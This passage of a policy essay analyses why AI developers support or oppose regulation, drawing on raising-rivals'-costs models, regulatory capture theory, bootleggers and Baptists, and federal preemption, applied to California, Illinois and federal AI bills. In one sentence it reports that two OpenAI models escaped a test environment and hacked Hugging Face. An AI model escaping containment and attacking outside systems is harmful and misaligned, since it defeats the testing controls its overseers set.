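| A is slightly better prepared | 0.8 and 1 | 12.96 | 10.24 | 5.20 |
| A is well prepared, but B is exempt | 0.2 and 0 | 13.94 | 17.08 | 4.13 |

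If A's cost is a fifth of B's, A gains from the rule, although the companies' combined profit falls and customers pay more. If it is four-fifths of B's, A ends up ahead of B but still earns less than it would without the rule. So critics who point out that a rule would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself have not shown that the company would want it.

The condition is easier to meet in a market with more companies. Kennard's appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* shows that with *N* companies, a company gains if its cost is below (*N* − 1)/*N* of its rivals' average. With six companies, the threshold is about 83 per cent.

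To test the theory, Kennard examined which companies lobbied for the 2009 House bill on tradable emission permits. Kennard started with 8,216 publicly traded American companies, but missing data reduced the sample to 2,722 in one analysis and 531 in the other. A company counted as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and publicly backed it. Kennard measured competitors' costs by the share of competitors located where electricity depended heavily on coal or, in the larger analysis, where there were coal reserves.

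Companies with high-cost competitors were more likely to lobby for the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' costs raised the probability by around 70 per cent relative to the usual rate, for example from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. A company's own location had no statistically significant effect. This fits poorly with cost incidence, which predicts that a company's own costs should matter most.

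These are correlations, as Kennard stresses, and location is a rough guide to cost. The data gave companies' headquarters addresses, and in a random sample of 100 companies, about 15 per cent produced nothing there. Kennard repeated the analysis 1,000 times with 15 per cent of the addresses scrambled, and the original estimates were larger than at least 95 per cent of the results. Wrong addresses are therefore unlikely to have produced the finding, but other differences between the companies could still explain part of it.

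### When everyone pays the same bill

Kennard's model deals with costs that rise with every unit a company sells. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, most earlier theory did the same. The TAKE IT DOWN Act imposes some costs of this type, because a platform with more uploads will probably get more removal requests. But writing a safety framework or paying for an audit is a fixed cost, which a developer has to bear whether its model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Fixed costs affect competition differently.

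Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the audit and hardly notice. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of its revenue, and might have to close or sell itself to a larger company. The audit wouldn't change how a large rival competes, though, because a fixed cost gives a company that stays in the market no reason to change its price or output.

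Fixed costs can also lead competing companies to support the same rule. In the market from the table, two companies earn 16 each when there is no rule. If a third, equally efficient company joined them, each would earn 9, and the newcomer would have a profit of 3 after paying 6 to enter. If the government required every company to buy an audit that costs 4, the newcomer would lose 1, so it would stay out. The two established companies would then earn 12 each after paying for the audit, more than the 9 they would have earned against a third competitor, even though neither has an advantage over the other.

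An audit that cost 2 would not keep the newcomer out, and the established companies would earn only 7 each. An audit that cost 8 would keep it out, but they would earn 8 each, less than they would with the newcomer and no audit. So the established companies gain only if the audit costs between 3 and 7. Kennard's appendix has a related result for costs that rise with output. Even the less prepared of two established companies may want a stricter rule if the extra strictness deters a new competitor.

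Regulation can help large companies in another way. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, connecting as if from France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

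One week after enforcement began, the sites' links to suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. In advertising, links fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25.3 per cent.

By the end of 2018, the overall number of links and the level of concentration had returned to where they were before enforcement, though advertising remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Regulators issued few fines that year, so websites may have cut suppliers for fear of being fined and then become less cautious. Johnson and colleagues also lacked a clean control group, so their evidence for the sudden change in the first week is more reliable than their evidence for the later recovery.

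Customers' choices, rather than the cost of compliance, may explain much of this effect. A website owner who fears a fine may prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or seems more likely to obey the law. A bank choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a developer that has passed an audit. A small developer that hasn't had an audit could then lose business even if the law didn't require one.

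OpenAI has described its own costs mainly in words, which makes it hard to put a dollar figure on frontier rules. The company said that stronger security for training and testing its models had required "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power, and caused great cost and delay to its research, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Some of these costs are fixed, but the computing power probably grows with the amount of training a developer does. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise the expense, since it makes the company look conscientious.

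### What coverage thresholds change

Taken alone, the theory predicts that leading AI developers will favour expensive frontier-model rules, because they have lawyers, security teams and safety researchers, and much of the compliance cost is fixed. Until mid-2026, most of them opposed such rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all criticised SB 1047, and OpenAI later opposed the milder SB 53.

The model does give a company that would gain from regulation one reason to stay quiet. Kennard finds that if the policymaker sees no value in a rule, the company that would benefit from it stops contributing, while its rival keeps paying to prevent it. This explains silence but not open opposition, such as OpenAI's letters against SB 1047.

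Coverage thresholds explain more. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼*, describes two levels of obligation in SB 53. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it has to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 applies the same revenue threshold to its audit requirement, so the cost of the audit can't drive a start-up below that threshold out of business.

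In the example where B is exempt, which resembles such a law, company A loses even though it can comply cheaply, and B earns more than it would without the rule. Kennard generalized this result for foreign competitors that a national law doesn't reach, and the same arithmetic applies to domestic companies below a threshold. If a law covers *M* of the *N* companies in a market, a covered company gains only if its cost is below (*M* − 1)/*N* of the average for the other covered companies.

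| Companies in the market | Companies the law covers | A covered company gains if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 83% of its rivals' average |
| 6 | 4 | 50% of the other covered companies' average |
| 6 | 2 | 17% of the other covered company's cost |

The more competitors a threshold exempts, the less likely the law is to benefit the companies it covers. With thresholds as high as those in California and Illinois, the theory predicts that any covered developer without a large cost advantage over the others will oppose frontier rules rather than welcome them.

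Lehane made a similar argument in OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, warning that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. This fits the model, in which a competitor outside the law always gains as the law gets stricter. But Lehane was arguing for a different state policy and had an interest in making the danger sound serious. How much Chinese companies would gain depends on whether customers see their AI models as good substitutes for American ones, which is an assumption of the model.

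A law with a revenue threshold can still hurt small companies as they grow, because a developer takes on new duties once its revenue passes $500 million. But if the audit costs $5 million, it would take 1 per cent of that developer's revenue, compared with 25 per cent for the start-up with $20 million. That is unlikely to stop a company that has grown so large.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all large enough to afford an audit, so the fixed costs of compliance give none of them an advantage over the others. One of them would gain only if its running costs rose much less than its rivals' did, or if it already did what the law required and they didn't.

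Anthropic's support for SB 53 may fit this description. 林 reports that Anthropic wanted public minimum standards because competitive pressure might otherwise lead companies to abandon their voluntary safety commitments. In that respect it resembles Bartel and Thomas's unionised companies, which already paid for safety and benefited when non-union competitors had to pay too. Anthropic could be motivated by safety, market share, or both. Either way, its support is some evidence that relative costs matter, because OpenAI faced the same duties and opposed the bill.

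Raising rivals' costs may better explain companies' support for some of the narrow laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no exemption for small platforms, so a small forum may have to build the kind of reporting system that YouTube already had. But if small forums take few viewers from YouTube, it gains little from burdening them. YouTube also endorsed the act later than one would expect of a company that hoped to use it against competitors.

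AB 3211 fits better, because its clause on hosting models without watermarks would have hurt competitors that give their models away far more than it hurt OpenAI, by making those models harder to distribute. The evidence is still only circumstantial, because the final amendments may have softened the clause before OpenAI's support became public.

### Did OpenAI ask for a barrier to competitors?

OpenAI resisted frontier AI rules for two years, then asked California in August 2026 to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models.

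Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller developers would have to pay for staff, technology, policies and review committees, which would slow them down. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and he rightly saw no contradiction, because a rule can both prevent accidents and protect incumbents.

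Critics can find support in OpenAI's own words. In a post on 12 August 2025 about its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to hold start-ups to rules written with large developers in mind: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes that sentence to the letter, but it comes from the post. The letter makes the same point in other words and asks the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies can bear more easily.

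So OpenAI knew a year before its request that compliance costs can keep small companies out. But it raised the point to ask for an exemption, which would have given away the advantage that critics accuse it of seeking. This doesn't prove that the company cared about start-ups, because in 2025 it was trying to limit what California required of everyone, and sympathy for small businesses is a popular argument against regulation. Still, a company that wanted to use SB 53 against start-ups had good reason not to mention them.

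In the same letter, OpenAI made a request that might have done more to hurt competitors. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had committed to both, and said it was among the first companies to do so, so it would have had little left to do under California's law. A large rival that had signed neither would have faced the full set of duties. But the rival could have escaped them by signing, so any advantage might not have lasted long.

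Whether the August 2026 request would create a barrier depends mostly on who would have to comply. If the monitoring duty applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, early-stage teams would be exempt, and Kimura's warning would come true only if the state later extended the duty to more companies. If it applied to everyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would reach companies that had raised a lot of money but did not yet sell much. The Illinois liability bill paired 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can probably pay for some monitoring. As computing gets cheaper, however, smaller companies will pass the 10^26 threshold.

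OpenAI continued to promise to protect small developers. Its June 2026 policy blueprint, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called for frontier rules that avoided "unnecessary barriers for startups, researchers, and developers building on top of frontier capabilities". Companies that build on OpenAI's models are its customers, so sparing them does OpenAI no harm and helps its sales. The start-ups that could threaten it are those that train their own frontier models.

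The September proposal was less clear about those start-ups. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would be "capability-based". A rule that depends on what a model can do would exempt most small companies, because their models aren't capable enough. But without a revenue test, it would cover a small company as soon as its models caught up with the leaders'.

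Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls the national rules OpenAI wanted a regulatory moat, but also says they would exempt start-ups and open-weight models, which anyone can download. If the exemption is as broad as Nair says, the rules could hardly protect OpenAI from start-ups, though they might protect it from large rivals. The article is weak evidence for the details, because its byline describes Nair as a "Forkast mind", which suggests that software wrote it.

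The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes a stronger version of the charge. It argues that well-resourced developers already do everything OpenAI was asking for, so the proposals would set a minimum that a large company meets easily but a smaller one needs a new department to reach. This is right about large developers if they really do all of it, but smaller ones would face that burden only if the law covered them. OpenAI's June blueprint had not settled whether it would. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint specified federal preemption far more fully than it defined its thresholds.

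OpenAI's large competitors are a more plausible target than start-ups. By August 2026 OpenAI had paid for new safeguards and paused some work on Astra, its next model, until it could improve security. If Google or Anthropic had not taken similar steps, they could have kept training at full speed unless a law made them slow down too. OpenAI might have wanted such a law to protect its lead, or because it thought careful companies should not have to fall behind careless ones.

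The law would be profitable for OpenAI in Kennard's sense only if it raised OpenAI's costs much less than its rivals'. It might, since OpenAI had already done much of the engineering. But if Google and Anthropic had comparable safeguards, the law would cost all three about the same and OpenAI would gain little. Outsiders can't yet say which case applies, because they can't easily tell how much monitoring each developer does during training.

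## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shifts the making or enforcement of regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Critics who call OpenAI's proposals a "moat" often mean that the company is shaping the law for its own benefit at the public's expense. A rule that raises a company's profits by burdening its rivals is not necessarily capture, because it can still be good for the public.

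*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. People often use the term more broadly, for any close contact between companies and officials. Under the paper's definition, lobbying is not capture if it fails or if the resulting law serves the public interest.

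*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured anything. YouTube, for example, endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but too late to have had much effect on its wording.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that laws with heavy compliance costs may also entrench large incumbents unintentionally. Legislators who require an expensive audit because they fear a catastrophe may be making a mistake, but this is not regulatory capture.

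*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture does not require bribery. It adds that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups, too, might try to shape AI rules in their favor. A bar association that got legislators to forbid chatbots from giving legal advice might be protecting clients, its members' fees, or both.

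### Stigler's claim and Peltzman's amendment

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as forbidding new competitors, and politicians need votes and money. As in Wilson's client politics, a small industry has more reason to organise than its many customers do, so it can usually offer politicians more. Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", a sentence that *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes.

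Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to keep trucks small. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks could not yet compete.

At least one episode in AI policy seems to fit Stigler's theory. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. But OpenAI then spent two years resisting rules for frontier models, which would be odd if it wanted regulation as a barrier.

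Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, amended the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Customers also vote, and they get angry if a regulator favours the industry too openly. In his model, the regulator therefore looks for the policy that wins the most support from the industry and its customers combined.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this gives the industry only part of what it wants. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and customers buy 10 − *p* units when the price is *p* dollars. Competition would push the price down to $2, and a monopolist would charge $6. A regulator who sets the price wins 1 point of political support for every dollar customers gain from buying the product (its value to them minus what they pay). The regulator wins 1.5 points for every dollar of profit, because companies notice and repay favours.

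| Price | Industry's profit | Customers' gain | Regulator's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0 | $32 | 32 |
| $4 | $12 | $18 | 36 |
| $6 | $16 | $8 | 32 |

The regulator does best by setting the price at $4. Near the monopoly price, another small increase adds almost nothing to profit but still costs customers a lot. Even if the regulator valued a dollar of profit three times as much as a dollar for customers, it would raise the price only to $5.20.

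AI laws don't set prices, but legislators can trade off strictness in the same way. If Peltzman is right, developers should get some concessions but not everything they want, and they should get less when the public is paying attention. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of the milder SB 53 a year later fit this well, but they are weak evidence for the theory because almost any compromise would fit, including one a governor reached by weighing the arguments on their merits.

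### What would prove capture

Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that scholars were too quick to find capture. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a three-part standard. Anyone alleging capture must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

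It is hard to judge whether an AI policy departs from the public interest, because people disagree about what regulation should achieve. When Wei and colleagues asked experts, they got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which can conflict with it. Someone who puts innovation first may think that removing audits from a bill improves it.

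Carpenter and Moss distinguish two forms of capture. In the form Stigler described, an industry uses regulation to create barriers to entry. In the other, which they call corrosive capture, the industry weakens rules or their enforcement. A company that wants a barrier should support a strict rule, while a company that wants weak rules should oppose it. An allegation of capture that doesn't specify the form can therefore fit either position, so neither support nor opposition is evidence of capture by itself.

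The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes AI companies cooperating with some oversight and opposing other oversight in the same period. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the federal AI safety institute, which AI Now takes as a sign that the government had accepted industry-led expertise. Meanwhile, much of the industry was fighting SB 1047. Corrosive capture could explain both, since the agreements were voluntary while the bill would have been binding. But a company could also think testing was useful and SB 1047 was a poor bill.

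Some of the bills from earlier sections come closer than others to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

| Bill | Did policy shift towards the industry? | Did the industry act to cause it? | What is still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, legislators removed an audit requirement | Yes, it opposed the audits | Whether the audits were worth their cost |
| California's SB 243 (AI companions) | Yes, legislators removed audits and exempted some products | Yes, it lobbied for changes | Whether the original bill would have protected children better |
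| Illinois's SB 3444 (liability shield) | No, the bill died in committee | Yes, its sponsor called it an initiative of OpenAI | That any shift took place |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No known shift | YouTube endorsed it late | Nearly everything |

The RAISE Act and SB 243 are the best candidates for regulatory capture, and both would be corrosive capture. SB 243 is the stronger case because Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians withdrew their support as the bill got weaker. These groups had no product to protect, so their judgement is decent evidence about what children needed.

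Even so, both laws impose duties that companies would not otherwise have had. Carpenter calls capture weak if the public is better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation. The evidence so far does not support calling either law more than weakly captured.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues more broadly that governments have abandoned safety rules in the belief that this will help them win an AI race, and that the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want simple stories. OpenAI, for one, made the race argument to the White House, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It is harder to show that such arguments changed policy, because American officials had their own reasons to worry about China and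 might have reached the same view if no company had written to them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, noticed that moral campaigners and profit-seeking companies often want the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he illustrated this with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians.

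The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds. That is reasonable for SB 53, which came from three advocacy groups. It is harder to identify the bootleggers, who support a rule because they profit from it, since a developer would need a large cost advantage to profit from such a rule. Auditors are better placed to profit, because Illinois's SB 315 guarantees them customers. But OpenAI, Google and Meta, the companies usually suspected of being bootleggers, all criticised SB 1047, so its moral supporters had few allies who stood to profit.

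Deepfake laws fit Yandle's theory unevenly. The victims and campaigners behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act are plainly Baptists. Companies that sell image-matching software may gain some business, and YouTube may gain slightly at the expense of small forums. Much more money is at stake in the NO FAKES Act. Record labels would gain a property right in singers' voices, which they could license or use to get imitations removed, and makers of general-purpose AI tools would get broad protection from liability. Yandle's theory explains the coalition behind the NO FAKES Act, a narrow harm law, better than the one behind SB 1047.

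A law isn't bad just because someone profits from it, since nearly every law helps somebody's business. Yandle observed that bootleggers care about a rule's details. They liked a ban on Sunday liquor sales but would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, although some Baptists might have. Critics should therefore look for a detail that raises a company's profits without serving the law's stated purpose.

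By that test, AB 3211's ban on hosting AI models that lacked watermarking is a poor example. It would have hurt OpenAI's competitors, but it also served the bill's purpose, because people could otherwise have made unmarked images with a downloaded model. SB 3444's liability shield is a much better example, because it is hard to see how protecting careless developers from lawsuits would have made catastrophes less likely.

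### What experts told Wei and colleagues

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and used prepared questions, with follow-ups allowed. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of which were in Europe. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

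| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers whose work officials use | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
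| Status | Winning deference through expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage, for example with sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slowing down the bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Far fewer interviews named money, which is central to Stigler's theory, as an important channel than named ideas or information, but a rarely mentioned channel could still be powerful. Some channels also overlap. Two experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry. He joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the European Union's AI rules. His case is an example of the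 "revolving door" between government and industry, but it also involves advocacy and status.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in one of them the expert thought that regulatory barriers to entry didn't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

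These opinions predate the fight over SB 1047 and the first state frontier-model law. The researchers also excluded anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. This made the experts more independent, but it left out the people who knew most about the companies' intent, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's standard to prove.

In three interviews, experts said that companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems. Companies followed a similar pattern from 2024 to mid-2026, and there is some theoretical reason to think the public could lose from it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it to a particular field. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less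 safe than no standard at all, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together.

The model isn't an argument against all narrow harm laws. Most of the people and platforms that the TAKE IT DOWN Act binds don't adapt AI models for anyone, so the model is less relevant to that act than to a law that regulates how hospitals or banks use AI but not the companies that develop it.

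### Newer studies

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how safety and privacy technology can influence the law. Its framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how the makers of file-sharing software tried to escape copyright law. A company can use technology to avoid a law or to change which laws it will face.

As an example of avoidance, they cite Google's response to a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy-protecting methods, including one that trains a model on users' devices so the company never collects their data. It added that such methods would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. As an example of change, they cite companies' own safety frameworks and tests, which can make voluntary standards look like an adequate substitute for law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued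 during the debate on SB 1047 that the science of testing AI was too new for very prescriptive legislation.

Yew and Judge rightly separate the political question from whether these technologies protect people, and they don't claim that the technologies fail to do so. They compare what companies say about a technology with how it could help them legally. This can show that safety work is politically useful to a company, but not that the company did the work for that reason. Amodei's argument may also have been correct.

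Yew and Judge worry about weak rules, but Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) warns that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf sees enormous potential for this in AI safety and criticises several proposals to prevent it. The danger is plausible because a few companies dominate the field and outsiders struggle to follow its technical details. But it depends heavily on how legislators draft the rules, and the California and Illinois laws are poor barriers to entry because of their revenue thresholds.

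*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what AI can do, and searches for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. It reports 249 instances. The most common justification, in 16 per cent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but their count can't establish that, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list of mechanisms includes ordinary lobbying and breaches of copyright or privacy law, which may have nothing to do with turning regulation against the public. The 25 articles from outside Reuters came from a pool that researchers had collected on this subject. Two people labelled each article independently, and for 35 of the 100 articles they initially chose no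 mechanism in common, although they later settled their differences by discussion.

Tran and colleagues tested whether AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They studied the comments that anyone can send a federal agency when it plans a rule or asks for information. If the companies were overwhelming regulators, their comments should contain more technical material than other people's. The researchers collected comments on 40 rule proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand.

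In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as companies, which suggests companies may leave formal legal arguments to their associations.

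Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all the self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 companies. But when companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators through information. But the study uses citations to measure information, and this measure is imperfect. A developer can tell an agency what happened inside its own laboratory without citing anything, and the agency may have no way to check. The study also doesn't follow the comments through to final rules, so it can't show who changed an official's mind. If Wei and colleagues' experts are right, most of the influence happens earlier, while officials are still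 deciding which questions to ask.

### Who writes the standards, who audits and who enforces

A statute usually leaves a lot undecided. It may require an "independent audit" without specifying what the auditor has to test or what counts as a failure, and those decisions can matter more to a company than whether the law exists.

Suppose an audit law would cost a developer $20 million a year under strict standards and $3 million under lenient ones, and that the two are equally likely if the law passes. The law would cost an average of $11.5 million a year. Fighting the bill could reduce its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, which would save the developer $1.15 million a year on average. Working on the standards could raise the chance of the lenient version from 50 to 70 per cent. If the bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing, that would save about $3.1 million a year on average (0.9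 × 0.2 × $17 million). If the chance is only 30 per cent, it would save about $1 million, and fighting the bill is slightly better.

Capture theory predicts that once a law looks likely, companies will care less about whether it passes than about who writes the standards, who audits and who enforces. It also predicts that they will keep trying to influence these decisions after the law takes effect, when few voters are watching.

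Developers already write many of their own standards. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer decides most of what goes into its safety framework. Some of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study raised this concern in early 2024, saying that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation. Lehane's request that California accept a European code or a federal agreement in place of its own requirements was also about whose standards would apply. OpenAI's support for bills on AI auditors and independent assessors fits the prediction too, although a company that sincerely wanted good audits would also have reason to support them.

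Auditing is especially open to capture if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, acknowledges that these regulators might help their customers cheat, but argues that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. That seems right, but the government would still need the money and expertise to recognise a lenient audit.

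Capture theory predicts that companies will prefer enforcement by a single agency to private lawsuits, because they can build a relationship with an agency but not with every future plaintiff. SB 315 fits that preference because it gives private individuals no right to sue. But the cost incidence theory predicts the same preference, since lawsuits are expensive. A company that accepts a strict law and then tries to weaken the agency's budget or its choice of auditors would be better evidence of capture. That evidence can't appear in Illinois for some time, because the audits don't begin until 2028.

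### Why regulators need the industry

Regulators still need companies' help. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, and a legislature that shut them out would write worse laws. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. If trade groups were right that parts of AB 3211 were technically infeasible, for example, listening to them improved the bill, even though it also saved their members money.

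Officials often can't tell useful advice from self-serving advice, because the same person gives both. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The staffer said they offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The staffer also said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than legislators do.

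Independent experts could help, but AI has few. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Their advice may still be right, but a legislator who asks a professor to check a company's claim should also ask who funds the professor's research. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise inside government and funding researchers and auditors independently of the industry. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough.

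Dickinson concludes instead that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general laws on fraud, injury and contracts, which no single industry wrote. This would give AI companies fewer rules to capture. But those laws mostly provide a remedy after someone has been hurt, which does little good if the harm is catastrophic, and companies that prefer weak rules would welcome this approach.

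## Trading narrow laws for federal preemption

A developer that defeats a bill in California can still lose in Illinois or New York. Companies in this position often ask Congress for a national law, even if they dislike regulation, because they are likely to face a strict rule in at least one state. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 5 per cent chance of passing a strict frontier-model rule. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The real risk is somewhat lower because states copy each other. One strict rule may be enough to affect a developer's business nationwide, since it usually sells the same model across the whole country.

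Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), used this idea to explain why Congress passed important federal air pollution laws in 1965 and 1967, before environmentalists had much of an organisation in Washington. If politicians respond to organised interests, those laws should have come later. They argued that two well-organised industries, carmakers and coal producers, faced state and local rules that differed from each other and kept getting stricter, which they liked even less than federal regulation. California had set emission standards for new cars and other states were considering their own. The carmakers stopped opposing national standards, and the 1967 law barred every state except California from setting separate ones.

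The carmakers' success didn't last. In 1970 Congress passed a far stricter Clean Air Act, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to politicians competing for credit for protecting the environment. An industry that seeks federal regulation can't be sure of controlling what Congress does later.

DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, applied similar reasoning to climate change. The federal government was not limiting greenhouse gases, so some states had begun to do so. They argued that these state rules could lead industry to seek the federal regulation it had opposed. A manufacturer wants one standard for a product it sells everywhere, and a company in a strict state wants its competitors elsewhere to bear the same costs.

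AI companies make the manufacturer's argument when they complain about a "patchwork" of state laws. The evidence for it is thin. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes asking supporters of preemption for examples of state AI rules that contradict each other. One replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the rules contradictory. Companies can usually comply with every state's rules by following the strictest one. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are also very similar. If state laws rarely conflict, a national law would mostly protect developers from stricter state laws in the future.

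### Floors, ceilings and bans

Whether a national law gives that protection depends on what it does to state laws. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops them from going further than the national law. Congress can also forbid states to regulate and put nothing in place of their rules, which Obsolete says Congress had never really done before.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters to a company. Suppose a developer has a 90 per cent chance of facing a strict state rule that would cost it $100 million a year. A milder national law would cost it $30 million, and complying with the state rule would also satisfy the national law.

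| Federal law | Can states go further? | Developer's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $90 million |
| Floor | Yes | $93 million |
| Ceiling | No | $30 million |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal rule | No | $0 |

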